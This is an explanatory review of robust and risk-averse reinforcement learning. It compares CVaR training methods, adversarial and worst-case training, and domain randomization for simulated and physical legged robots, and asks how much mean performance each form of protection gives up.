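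### Preparing for extreme conditions

Even a realistic adversary can lower return if the uncertainty set contains extreme conditions. To measure this, researchers need to vary the adversary's strength while keeping training problems to a minimum. *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* (Lutter, Belousov and colleagues, 2021) came close to this on three small systems: a pendulum, a cartpole, and a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm with a pendulum swinging freely from its end. In each, the controller must swing the pendulum up and balance it.

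Their method, robust fitted value iteration, trains a network to estimate the value V(x) of each state x. The equations of motion are known, so the researchers could derive formulas for the best action and the worst disturbance. The action pushes the system toward higher values, and the disturbance pushes it the opposite way. For a disturbance of strength α that acts directly on the state, the formula is

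$$\xi^* = -\alpha \, \frac{\nabla_x V}{\lVert \nabla_x V \rVert}$$

Other disturbances alter the commands and the observations, and change the model's parameters by up to 15%. Formulas supply both sides' moves, so there is no second network to train. The offline version also samples states from the whole range, so it doesn't have to discover good ones. The table compares it with the same algorithm without an adversary. All rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

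| Controller | Pendulum, simulated | Cartpole, simulated | Furuta, simulated | Cartpole, physical | Furuta, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −30.5 | −24.2 | −27.7 | −143.7 | −82.1 |
| Robust | −32.7 | −27.1 | −41.3 | −74.1 | −278.0 |

Both controllers succeeded in every simulated trial, but the robust controller's reward was 7% worse on the pendulum, 12% worse on the cartpole and 49% worse on the Furuta pendulum. *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (2021), an earlier report on the method, raised α in steps from zero to full strength and found that the offline version's final performance decreased only marginally. That finding fits the pendulum and cartpole results better than the Furuta pendulum result.

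The adversary also made the controller stiffer, meaning it reacted to small deviations with large commands. On the physical Furuta pendulum, these commands combined with minor delays in the control loop to cause rapid shaking during balancing. The stiffer controller's total penalty was more than three times the ordinary controller's, though Lutter and colleagues note that the two earned comparable rewards for the swing-up alone.

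On the physical cartpole, the robust controller's stiffness helped because its strong commands overcame the friction that holds the cart in place. It succeeded in all trials, while the ordinary controller succeeded in 73%. With 3 grams or more added to a Furuta pendulum, the ordinary controller needed several attempts to swing it up, but the robust controller's movement stayed the same.

The sweep doesn't fully separate the effect of extreme conditions from that of an unrealistic adversary, because the simulated disturbances can still change at every instant. But it suggests that on simple systems, a policy can be trained for strong disturbances with little loss of simulated reward.

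### When the training fails

Robust fitted value iteration also has an online version that learns only from states its current policy visits. According to *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, this version began to fail when the adversary's strength, α, exceeded 0.3 on the cartpole and 0.1 on the Furuta pendulum. The offline version learned both tasks with the adversary at full strength, and the online version learned both without an adversary.

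Lutter and colleagues explain that early in training, the adversary prevents the policy from ever reaching the upright position. With no experience of success and a small penalty on every action, the policy often learns to do nothing. The two versions have the same objective and the same adversary, so the entire loss comes from training. The self-paced training of Satheesh and colleagues, described earlier, avoids the problem by starting with a weak adversary.

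Training two networks against each other can also stop at a poor compromise. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, replaced the contest with a series of ordinary learning problems. Their method, IWOCS (incremental worst-case search), works as follows:

1. Train a default policy with domain randomization.
2. Search the uncertainty set for the masses and friction at which the current policy does worst.
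3. Train an ordinary policy for those conditions alone, using SAC.
4. Combine the specialised policies. In each state, the controller follows the one with the lowest estimated return, and it falls back on the default policy in unfamiliar states.
5. Repeat the search and training until the worst case stops changing or the training budget runs out.

They tested IWOCS on eleven combinations of robot and uncertainty set, with the same number of training steps as the other methods. On a worst-case scale where TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, IWOCS averaged 1.88, or 2.04 when it used an exhaustive grid search to find the worst conditions. RARL scored 0. For average return, IWOCS scored 3.01, M2TD3 0.45 and RARL −1.71. RARL's average-return score probably reflects a copying error, because four of its eleven raw average returns and their reported spreads are identical to its worst-case results.

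On Hopper with three uncertain parameters, IWOCS had 4.5 times M2TD3's worst-case return and 3.9 times its average return. The two-player training may not be why M2TD3's return was low. Zouitine and colleagues also published the worst-case return of the default policy, before any search for bad conditions. The next table compares it with the final result of the grid-search version, for two uncertain parameters. Both columns are multiples of M2TD3's worst-case return.

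| Robot | Default policy | After IWOCS |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.60 | 1.16 |
| Hopper | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Walker | 1.20 | 1.31 |

On Hopper, the worst-case search brought no improvement, and the default policy already had more than six times M2TD3's worst-case return. Much of that lead came from using SAC, since domain randomization with TD3 didn't match M2TD3 there. On HalfCheetah, the search nearly doubled the default policy's worst-case return, raising it above M2TD3's.

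Unlike M2TD3, IWOCS also switches between policies during an episode. It uses only the specialised policies whose models predicted the robot's last movement accurately enough. This gives the controller some information about its conditions, so part of its advantage may come from that information rather than from better training.

### How much of the loss does protection require?

If one policy has a higher average return than another and protects at least as well, the need for protection doesn't explain the other policy's lower average. This is clearly the case for M2TD3 on HalfCheetah. The vanilla time-constrained policy receives no more information than M2TD3, yet it has more than twice the average return and a better worst case. On Hopper and Walker, its average return is 1,563 and 760 points higher than M2TD3's, with no sign of a lower worst case. At least on these robots, most or all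 of the gap in average return between the two policies comes from the assumed adversary and the training, which engineers can change while still aiming for robustness.

Ant is different because time-constrained training, like domain randomization, raises its average return but leaves it almost unprotected against the worst case. IWOCS also protects Ant less well than M2TD3 does. Some of M2TD3's loss on Ant may therefore be inherent in preparing one policy for such an extreme range of leg masses.

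## What do risk-averse agents give up to protect their worst outcomes?

A policy can do badly even when its model of the world is correct, simply through bad luck. Risk-averse agents accept a lower mean return to make unlucky episodes less costly. Many of them maximise CVaR, the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. If q_u(R) is the return that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u(R)\,du$$

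Suppose policy A earns 100 with probability 0.95 and loses 200 otherwise, for a mean of 85. Half of its worst 10% of episodes return −200 and the other half return 100, so its CVaR at 10% is −50. Policy B always earns 70, so its mean and CVaR are both 70. Choosing B over A gives up 15 points of mean return and raises CVaR by 120 points.

A's CVaR rises with α and reaches 70 at α = 0.5, so an agent prefers B when α is below 0.5 and A when α is above it.

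This loss of 15 differs from the nominal loss in earlier sections because the mean includes the bad episodes. B earns 30 less than A in a normal episode and 270 more in a bad one, so the two have the same mean reward if 10% of episodes are bad, twice the assumed 5%. An owner who trusts the 5% and cares only about the average should choose A. B suits an owner who suspects the true rate is above 10%, or for whom a bad episode does harm that the reward doesn't include.

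### How much loss does the best tail require?

CVaR does not measure returns above the tail. Suppose policy C earns 70 in half of its episodes and 90 in the other half. Its CVaR at 10% is 70, the same as B's, but its mean is 80. An agent that maximises only CVaR may therefore choose B and give up 10 points of mean return. In 2022, Rigter and colleagues proposed choosing the policy with the highest mean among those with the best CVaR, which here is C.

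Their rule also separates the price of protection from waste. If π₀ is the best risk-neutral policy and Π* is the set of policies with the best CVaR, the price is

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\pi_0)] - \max_{\pi \in \Pi^*} \mathbb{E}[R(\pi)]$$

In the example, the price is 5. B gives up 15, so the other 10 are waste.

A risk-averse agent can give up almost all of its mean gain to protect its worst outcomes. In a betting game from *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025), the player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything each time gives the highest mean gain, about 252 tokens, but 74% of games end with no tokens. A standard CVaR algorithm learned to bet almost nothing. It gave up nearly all of that gain for a CVaR close to zero, which a player could also get by never betting.

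A cautious agent can earn more on average than the CVaR-optimal policy without lowering its CVaR. Mead and colleagues put the 20% quantile of the CVaR-optimal policy at a gain of 16 tokens, so the policy at least doubles its money in about 80% of games. Once the player is more than 16 tokens ahead, betting the surplus can't lower the CVaR, and each bet earns 60% of the stake on average. A pure CVaR maximiser is indifferent to these bets, but an agent that follows Rigter and colleagues' rule takes them.

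### CVaR as a contest with a limited adversary

Chow and colleagues showed in 2015 that maximising CVaR is equivalent to maximising mean return against an adversary that can change the probabilities of events, but can't make any course of events more than 1/α times as likely as it is under the nominal model. With α = 0.1, the limit is a factor of ten. Against policy A, the adversary raises the probability of losing 200 from 5% to 50%, which lowers the mean return to −50, the same as A's CVaR. In a task with many steps, the adversary can use up this factor at once or spread it out, but its changes along any one episode can't multiply to more than ten. A CVaR agent is therefore a robust agent whose uncertainty set contains reweighted versions of the nominal model. Reweighting can't introduce events that have zero probability under that model, so training for CVaR in a simulator with fixed limb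 masses gives no guarantee for a robot with a heavier leg.

### Mean and tail side by side

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) compared a risk-neutral agent, a standard CVaR agent and an agent trained with the paper's own method, CeSoR, on three tasks.

In the guarded maze, reaching the target earns 16 points and each step subtracts one point, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The long route avoids the guard.

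In the server task, an agent decides every minute how many servers to pay for. On average, one in 72 one-hour episodes has a surge that doubles the number of requests. The total cost is the cost of the servers plus a cost for the time users wait. The table rescales the published percentage differences so that the risk-neutral agent's costs are 100.

| Agent | Maze: mean return | Maze: CVaR at 5% | Servers: mean cost | Servers: CVaR cost at 1% |
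|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 4 | −63 | 100 | 100 |
| Standard CVaR | −32 | −32 | 160 | 67 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 | 107 | 56 |

In the maze, CeSoR loses 2 points of mean return and gains 56 in the tail, while the standard CVaR agent loses 36 and gains 31. At least 34 of the 36 points the standard agent loses are unnecessary, since CeSoR improves the tail more while losing only 2.

The 2-point loss in mean return is also small compared with the uncertainty an owner might have about how often the guard appears. The risk-neutral agent takes the short route, so each percentage-point increase in the guard's frequency lowers its mean return by about 0.32 points. If the guard appeared in about 26% of episodes instead of 20%, CeSoR's mean return would match the risk-neutral agent's.

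The server results follow the same pattern. The standard CVaR agent keeps eight servers running at all times. The risk-neutral agent normally uses four and CeSoR five, and both add more during a surge. The fifth server raises the normal server bill by a quarter, but CeSoR's total mean cost is only 7% higher than the risk-neutral agent's, partly because users wait less. The standard agent's mean cost is 60% higher, and at least 53 of those 60 percentage points added no protection.

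In the driving task, the agent must follow an erratic car as closely as it can without hitting it. The lead car chooses a new action 20 times per episode, with a 0.2% chance each time of braking hard, so it brakes hard in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR's CVaR cost at 1% was 28% lower than that of the risk-neutral and standard CVaR agents. It avoided the risk-neutral agent's rare collisions by keeping a larger distance and using the accelerator and brake less often. The standard CVaR agent stayed even further behind the lead car, but its worst outcomes were still worse than the risk-neutral agent's.

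### How training can overlook every success

The standard algorithm fails because of which episodes it learns from. It runs a batch of N episodes, finds the α-quantile q̂ of their returns, and changes the policy in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q} (R_i - \hat q)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

where τᵢ is the sequence of states and actions in episode i and θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters. Every episode in the sum makes its own actions less likely, in proportion to how far its return fell below q̂. Episodes above q̂ have no effect. With 400 episodes per batch and α = 5%, the algorithm learns from the worst 20 and discards 380.

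Greenberg and colleagues call the result "blindness to success". Early in the maze training, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short route and 10% by the long one. The algorithm learned to avoid the guard, and the long route's share rose as high as 50% around the fifteenth update. But the long-route episodes were never among the worst 5%, so the algorithm never learned to prefer that route.

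After about ten updates, the worst 5% of most batches contained only episodes in which the agent met no guard and never reached the target. These episodes all returned −32, so q̂ was also −32. Every term in the sum was therefore zero, and learning practically stopped.

Bigger batches don't solve this. Greenberg and colleagues proved that if the worst 25% of episodes share the same return, an algorithm with α = 5% and 400 episodes per batch has less than a one in ten million chance of escaping within a million updates. Starting from a risk-neutral policy didn't work either, because it encouraged the short route. A different type of algorithm, which learned the whole distribution of returns and trained for CVaR, also scored −32 on both measures.

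### What the repairs recover

A low return can come from bad luck or from bad actions. CeSoR tries to learn from episodes with bad luck and good actions. It starts with α = 1, so that it learns from every episode, and lowers α to its target over the first 80% of training. Meanwhile, a sampler learns which conditions produce low returns and generates more of them, such as mazes where guards appear more often and impose larger penalties. The algorithm reweights these episodes to correct for the changed probabilities. Both parts were necessary in the maze. With only the gradual change in α, the agent took the short route, and with only the sampler, training still did not learn from episodes that took the long one.

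The sampler requires control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this requirement by mixing a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one. In each state, the agent follows the adjustable policy with a probability learned for that state, and the risk-neutral policy otherwise. The risk-neutral policy can learn from all episodes. In the paper's version of the maze, the trained agent relied on the adjustable policy mainly near the start, where the routes divide, and on the risk-neutral one afterwards.

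Return Capping keeps all episodes but treats any return above a cap k as equal to k. Mead and colleagues proved that if k is the α-quantile of the best CVaR policy's returns, maximising the mean capped return also maximises CVaR. In the opening example, B's quantile is 70. With that cap, A scores 0.95 × 70 − 0.05 × 200 = 56.5 and B scores 70, so the agent correctly chooses B. Policy C also scores 70, so capping, like CVaR, doesn't distinguish between policies that differ only in their better outcomes.

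In practice k isn't known in advance, so the algorithm estimates it from recent episodes and applies a minimum value chosen by the user. In a harder version of the guarded maze, all six Return Capping runs found the long route. A CVaR version of PPO found it in two of six runs, settled on the short route in one, and never reached the target in the other three. The standard CVaR algorithm never reached the target.

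Mead and colleagues published CVaR curves but no mean returns. But the reward rules show roughly how much mean return an agent can be expected to lose by protecting its worst outcomes in some of these tasks. In Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft must touch down gently, both teams added a random bonus or penalty for landing on the right-hand side. They put a similar random reward on the short route through their grid mazes. The table compares avoiding the random reward with accepting it, assuming the agent otherwise performs equally well.

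| Task | α | Mean return given up | CVaR gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid maze, Luo and colleagues | 10% | 2 | 51 |
| Grid maze, Mead and colleagues | 20% | 8 | 34 |
| Lunar Lander, Luo and colleagues | 10% | 0 | 175 |
| Lunar Lander, Mead and colleagues | 20% | 70 | 70 |

In Luo and colleagues' version of Lunar Lander, the random reward averages zero, so an agent can avoid it without lowering its mean return. Their mixture policy landed on the safe side more often than the risk-neutral agent and ended with a comparable return. This is good evidence that their training gave up little return unnecessarily, but the task can't show whether protection is worth a lower mean return.

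Mead and colleagues added 70 points to the mean reward for landing on the right, which forces a choice between a higher mean reward and protection against the worst outcomes. The mixture policy became risk-neutral, so it gained no protection and gave up no mean reward. The CVaR version of PPO landed on the left but stayed too cautious to improve further. Return Capping learned to land on the left without being too cautious, but it first needed a risk-neutral policy to set its minimum cap, which took another 400,000 training steps.

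*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) combines CVaR with the average of the tail quantiles in its training objective. Because CVaR equals that average, the target stays the same, but the algorithm can learn from every episode. Luo and Delage tested the method with ten random seeds per task and 20 episodes per update. In Lunar Lander, again with a random reward that averages zero, their agent and Return Capping both reached high mean returns, but only their agent landed on the safe side almost every time. It also had the highest CVaR.

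Their maze results are less favourable to Return Capping than those of Mead and colleagues. Return Capping reached high returns but took the safe route in only some runs. The two teams used different training procedures, which may explain why their results differ. On the pendulum-balancing task, Return Capping again had a high mean return but didn't consistently avoid the noisy region. A small loss of mean return is therefore a good result only if the agent has become safer.

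Luo and Delage also left out two robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, on which the mixture policy had earlier seemed to succeed where standard CVaR training failed. They found that agents could collect high returns with these robots while wandering near the starting point, so it is unclear what cautious behaviour would look like.

Blindness to success is easier to fix when the agent only decides when to stop. For example, the holder of a financial option can't influence the underlying prices, so an algorithm can calculate what every other exercise date would have paid. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (Jeong and Hong, 2026) uses these calculated payoffs and also lowers α gradually from 1. Across 24 option-pricing configurations, its method had the highest mean CVaR and the shortest training time of the CVaR methods tested. The same calculation isn't possible for a walking robot, because a different step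 would have changed what happened next.

### Applying CVaR once or at every step

In all the results so far, the agent applies CVaR once, to the return of the whole episode. Other agents apply it at every step, to the next reward plus a future value that is itself a CVaR, so their caution can compound.

Suppose an agent faces ten rounds, each with a 10% risk of losing 100 points. The mean total loss is 100. In the worst 10% of episodes, the agent loses about 285 on average, so the whole-return CVaR is about −285. Step-by-step CVaR with the same α counts a loss in every round and gives −1,000, an outcome with a probability of one in ten billion. To remove all the risk, a whole-return agent would accept a fixed loss of up to about 285 points, but a step-by-step agent would accept up to 1,000, which could lower its mean return by 900 points.

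The step-by-step version gives the adversary a new factor of ten in every round. Similarly, the rectangular adversary could make both of the Mars rover's channels unreliable at once.

Step-by-step CVaR is sometimes less pessimistic than whole-return CVaR. Suppose a coin toss leads either to a certain loss of 4 or to a 25% chance of losing 10. With α = 0.5, the whole-return CVaR is −5.5 and the step-by-step CVaR is −5. Mead and colleagues warn that the step-by-step version can make agents too cautious or too optimistic.

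The main argument for it is time consistency, which *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) calls fundamental. Under a time-consistent measure, if two plans have the same outcome today and the first is no riskier from tomorrow onward, the first must also be no riskier when assessed today. Whole-return CVaR violates this condition. In the betting game, a player who is far ahead can gamble the surplus without affecting the original objective, but a fresh CVaR calculation at that point would favour protecting at least some of it. Similarly, a delivery robot well ahead of schedule might take a risky shortcut because even a long delay would leave the trip outside the worst 10%.

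Whole-return CVaR is also harder to optimise, because the best action can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, which the agent may have to track. Chow and colleagues proposed a planning method that divides the adversary's power between steps, but Luo and colleagues report that later researchers found counterexamples. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the method's failures to inconsistent risk levels across the calculation. These failures do not affect the equivalence between CVaR and the limited adversary.

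A compromise would be to change α from step to step so that the step-by-step decisions agree with the whole-return objective. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a proof that this is possible under technical conditions, but notes that the right sequence of α values is hard to derive.

Whether to apply CVaR at each step or to the whole return depends on the harm. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) describes the step-by-step version as a way to keep agents out of catastrophic states, and the whole-return version as favouring actions that perform better in general. If one bad step can destroy the machine, later rewards can't make up for it, so caution at every step is reasonable. For delays or money, which add up over an episode, whole-return CVaR seems more suitable.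 *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) points out that it is also easier to interpret. An owner can understand "the average of the worst 10% of trips" and compare it directly with the mean.

A popular shortcut is to estimate the distribution of future returns and always choose the action with the best CVaR from the current state. According to Luo and colleagues, Lim and Malik showed with counterexamples that this can fail to find the best policy under either definition. In the guarded maze, Greenberg and colleagues tested the shortcut with an agent that used CVaR only to choose actions. Its mean return was −32, and its CVaR of −39 was worse than that of an agent that never reached the target.

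*Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Frey and colleagues, 2024) applies risk-averse training to a physical robot, the four-legged ANYmal. The training estimates the distribution of future returns and applies a risk measure to it. The operator can adjust the robot's behaviour from risk-averse to risk-seeking with a single setting while the robot is running. This could limit the loss of mean return, because the operator can reduce caution on a flat floor and increase it near a drop. But the controller applies the risk measure separately in each state, so the setting doesn't directly determine how the worst 10% of walks will turn out. The operator would have to measure the robot's speed and falls at each setting to know how much performance that level of caution gives up.

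## Do legged robots trained to be robust walk more slowly?

Unlike the adjustable ANYmal controller, most walking policies have a level of caution fixed during training, usually through domain randomization. Whether domain randomization slows them down depends on the range of conditions used. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025) compared ranges most directly in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, using a 100-kilogram humanoid named TOCABI. The policy trained on a medium range followed a commanded forward speed with the smallest error, followed by the policy trained on a wide range and then the one trained on a narrow range.

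### How a walking policy learns to be cautious

TOCABI's training is typical. The simulator runs 4,096 copies of the robot at once. At the start of each episode, it randomizes limb mass, floor friction, motor strength and the delay before a command takes effect. It also occasionally pushes each robot by setting its horizontal velocity to a random value of up to 0.5 m/s. The policy receives joint angles and speeds, the body's tilt and rotation, and the commanded velocity, and it controls 12 leg joints 125 times a second. An episode lasts up to 20 seconds and ends early if the robot falls. A full training run contains about 91 days of simulated walking.

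The reward leaves room for slow walking. With v as the forward speed, in metres per second, the term for following the command is

$$1.2\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(v_{\text{command}} - v)^2}{0.15}\right)$$

A robot that walks 0.2 m/s too slowly loses about 0.28 points of reward per step. All the reward terms, including those for posture and foot placement, total at most about 13 points per step, so the slow robot loses roughly 2% of its reward. It still earns more overall if the slower gait keeps it upright more than about 2% longer. When conditions vary little, even a fast robot may rarely fall, and then slowing down doesn't increase its total reward. As conditions vary more, fast robots fall more often and slowing down becomes more worthwhile.

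In the extreme case, the same logic favours standing still. In *CoRe-MoE* (2026), a humanoid earns 3 points per step for staying upright and up to 2 for matching the commanded velocity. If these were the only rewards, standing would earn more than walking whenever the walker fell, on average, before completing 60% of the episode. The reward also includes a 0.5-point penalty for not moving on command, which would lower that threshold to 50%. Lutter and colleagues' controllers learned to do nothing for a similar reason.

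Researchers also blame wide randomization ranges for short steps, stiff joints and high energy use. This is plausible because short steps keep the feet under the body, stiff joints resist pushes, and a crouch leaves the legs room to extend but makes the knee motors work harder. For steps and energy, though, researchers mostly make the argument without reporting a measured difference between narrow and wide ranges. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), for instance, warns that broad randomization may make a policy conservative even on the nominal robot and reduce its precision.

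Xiao, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition* that policies for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, carried the body lower when trained with randomization, and that wider randomization ranges led to lower returns at the end of training. The lower returns are weaker evidence of a performance loss under nominal conditions than they seem, because they are partly due to harder training conditions, such as heavier bodies and stronger pushes.

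Some training ranges include robots that can't exist, and practicing on them can lower a policy's return without making any real robot more robust. In *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019) deliberately started with such ranges for the simulated Hopper and HalfCheetah, including negative torso sizes. Their algorithm then shifted training toward conditions in which the policy could earn a high reward. For Hopper, the torso-size range shrank from [−0.1, 0.2] to [0.0015, 0.09].

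### Early experiments on physical robots

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, taught the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, to trot and gallop. They rewarded distance covered and penalized energy use, so slow or wasteful gaits earned less. To make the simulator accurate, they took a Minitaur apart to measure and weigh its pieces, and modelled its motors and delays. To make the policies robust, they tried randomized physics, random pushes and a smaller set of sensor readings. Both gaits worked on the physical robot and used less energy than gaits hand-designed by experts at the same speed. This shows that a policy can be efficient and still transfer to hardware, but the comparison doesn't measure nominal loss because its baseline is a hand-designed gait rather than a nominal policy.

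Simulated speed can also be a misleading baseline, because rejecting a policy that is fast only in simulation gives up no real speed. On the Minitaur, controllers that worked in simulation with an idealised motor model often left the real robot sinking to its feet, because the torque of real motors levels off at high currents.

Two years later, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, found that another four-legged robot, the Laikago, needed no randomization. They trained walking, trotting and pacing policies on a single set of physical parameters and ran them directly on the robot. While trotting, the real Laikago carried an extra 10 kilograms and coped with a delay of 16 milliseconds, although its delay was usually under 4. The manufacturer's figure for body mass was typically within 5% of the true value. Because the policy trained without randomization already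 tolerated much larger errors than it was likely to meet, randomization could add little protection.

Earlier researchers had failed to transfer policies for the same kinds of motion to the same robot model without further adaptation. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference in results to other design choices. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, and its joints were much softer, with a position gain of 40 instead of 220. They conclude that randomizing parameters that cause no trouble can make a policy conservative while adding little robustness. But their main robustness tests don't measure speed. A trial counted as a success if the robot kept its balance for more than 10 seconds, even if it didn't follow the commanded speed.

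*Barkour* (Caluwaerts, Iscen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an obstacle course for four-legged robots, modelled on dog agility contests. A standard set of randomized simulation parameters worked well at speeds below about 1 m/s. But in jumping and slope climbing, where the robot could exceed 2 m/s, its behaviour on hardware differed noticeably from the simulation. The team then randomized more, varying the torso's resistance to rotation between 40% and 165% of its normal value and adding variation in motor behaviour and joint friction. They describe these additions as critical for transfer to the physical robot.

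In this case, wider randomization helped make fast motion possible. In one run the robot reached 2.3 m/s during its jump, although it cleared the half-metre board in only 38% of attempts. *No More Blind Spots* (2025) reports a similar benefit from randomizing motor strength on a two-legged robot, whose knee motor can reach its torque limit when the robot steps up half a metre.

The Barkour robot averaged 24.6 seconds on a course that two small dogs ran in about 9. That gap should not be counted as a loss from robust training. Caluwaerts and colleagues attribute the robot's slowness on the weave poles, for example, to its rigid spine and wide body.

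### Narrow, medium and wide ranges on one robot

Cha and colleagues changed the ranges of the physical parameters while keeping the robot and the strength of the pushes the same. The table shows some of the ranges and the resulting error in forward speed. The error is a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large deviations.

| | Narrow | Medium | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limb mass, relative to normal | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
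| Motor strength | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay | up to 5 ms | up to 10 ms | up to 15 ms |
| Error in forward speed | 0.345 m/s | 0.201 m/s | 0.265 m/s |

Widening the randomization range from medium to wide raised the error by 32%, or 0.064 m/s, which is 8% of the commanded 0.8 m/s. This supports the warning about excessive randomization, but narrowing the range raised the error by 71%. Neither change had much effect on sideways walking or turning.

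The narrow policy's poor result may be a transfer failure. Cha and colleagues trained their policies in the Isaac Gym simulator and tested them under nominal conditions in another, MuJoCo. Simulators compute contacts and motor forces somewhat differently, even with the same masses and friction, so the narrow policy may have followed commands very well in Isaac Gym and then struggled in MuJoCo. Testing in a second simulator is fairer for someone who wants to use the robot, because hardware will differ from the training simulator too. However, it is less suitable for calculating a nominal loss.

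The comparison also has no policy trained without randomization, so it can't show how much performance was lost by training on the medium range. It gives only one error per range, with no spread between training runs, so part of the difference between medium and wide could be due to chance. The speed error also doesn't show whether the robot moved slower or faster than commanded.

### Stronger disturbances without slower walking

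The same researchers also tried another way to make TOCABI robust. At the start of each episode, they created a small neural network with random weights. Throughout the episode, this network converted the robot's current state into extra torques of up to 50 newton-metres at the joints and forces of up to 80 newtons on the body. Because these disturbances depend on the robot's state, they can imitate effects that a simulator may leave out, such as flexible joints or sticky gears.

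They compared this method with ordinary domain randomization over the medium range and with random force injection, which adds forces that don't depend on the robot's state. The table shows each policy's average speed in MuJoCo when the commanded speed was 0.8 m/s.

| Training method | Nominal conditions | High joint damping and friction | Springs added to the joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.42 m/s | 0.17 m/s | 0.00 m/s |
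| Random force injection | 0.72 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| State-dependent torques | 0.83 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

The speeds are more useful for ranking the methods than for calculating a percentage loss, so the apparent halving of speed under domain randomization may not be accurate. With domain randomization, the robot averaged 0.42 m/s, which is 0.38 m/s below the command, so its root mean square error must have been at least 0.38 m/s. The error given earlier was 0.201 m/s, so the two tests must have differed in some way. The tracking errors give the same ranking as the speeds, with 0.201 m/s for domain randomization, 0.145 for random forces and 0.134 for state-dependent torques.

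In a separate test, 2,048 simulated robots tried to walk at 0.4 m/s for 20 seconds under the conditions used for domain randomization. The success rate was 94.1% for the policy trained with domain randomization, 82.3% for the one trained with random forces and 99.7% for the one trained with state-dependent torques. The random-force policy walked faster than the domain-randomized one but fell more often, which looks like a trade-off between speed and robustness. But the state-dependent policy walked fastest and fell least, so robustness alone can't explain why the domain-randomized policy was slower.

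One reason may be that half of the simulated robots trained without extra torques. This gave the policy plenty of practice at undisturbed walking, which Cha and colleagues consider necessary for learning a proper gait. Ordinary domain randomization, by contrast, altered every robot's physics.

On the physical TOCABI, all three methods followed commands about equally well on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor. The team then changed the robot's feet, added batteries to its body and had it walk across a soft gym mat at 0.4 m/s. The domain-randomized policies from all three training runs fell. Some of the random-force policies crossed the mat, and all the state-dependent policies crossed it. Stronger disturbances in training made the robot more reliable on the mat with no visible loss of accuracy on the laboratory floor.

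The choice of learning algorithm also matters. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained the Unitree G1 and Booster T1 humanoids with pushes every 1 to 3 seconds. Their modified versions of SAC and TD3 quickly learned to follow velocity commands, while PPO struggled with the same pushes. PPO might have caught up with more training time, but a team that used only PPO and stopped early could easily have blamed the pushes for its robot's poor walking.

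*HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is a counterexample to the idea that randomization makes joints stiff. The researchers trained humanoids to walk in a human-like way. When they first ran the final policy on a physical G1, the robot's ankles were too stiff, and it often stumbled when a foot landed at an unusual angle. The stiffness had caused no problems in simulation. They added random bumps to the simulated ground, which exposed the policy to many more ankle angles and impacts. To preserve the human-like style, they introduced the bumps only halfway through the first phase of training, after the policy had practised on flat ground.

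The added randomization reduced the stumbling, but the researchers give no speeds or stumble counts from before the change. The G1 could still walk fast after the change. When it was commanded to walk at 1.79 m/s, its steady speed was off by 0.07 m/s in simulation and 0.08 m/s on hardware. The humanoids trained with human motion data reached high speeds more gradually than those trained without it. Both kinds of policy used the same randomization, so the human data is the more likely cause.

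*HuMBLE* also reports a case in which robustness did reduce precision. The G1's estimate of its own speed can become noisy and drift outdoors, so the team trained another version of the policy that doesn't use it. This version walked stably but followed commands less precisely, because it lacked information that helps when the estimate is good.

### Can a robot infer its conditions and speed up?

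In rapid motor adaptation (RMA), which Kumar, Fu and colleagues introduced in 2021, a legged robot's policy trains in simulation, where it receives a compressed description of conditions such as payload and friction. A second network learns to estimate that description from the robot's recent movements and commands, so the physical robot can adjust as it walks.

Knowing the physical parameters raised average return for most of the MuJoCo robots, so good estimates of them could plausibly recover some speed. But the training range still matters. The forward speed of TOCABI's policies depended heavily on it, even though they also have a memory network that summarises recent sensor readings.

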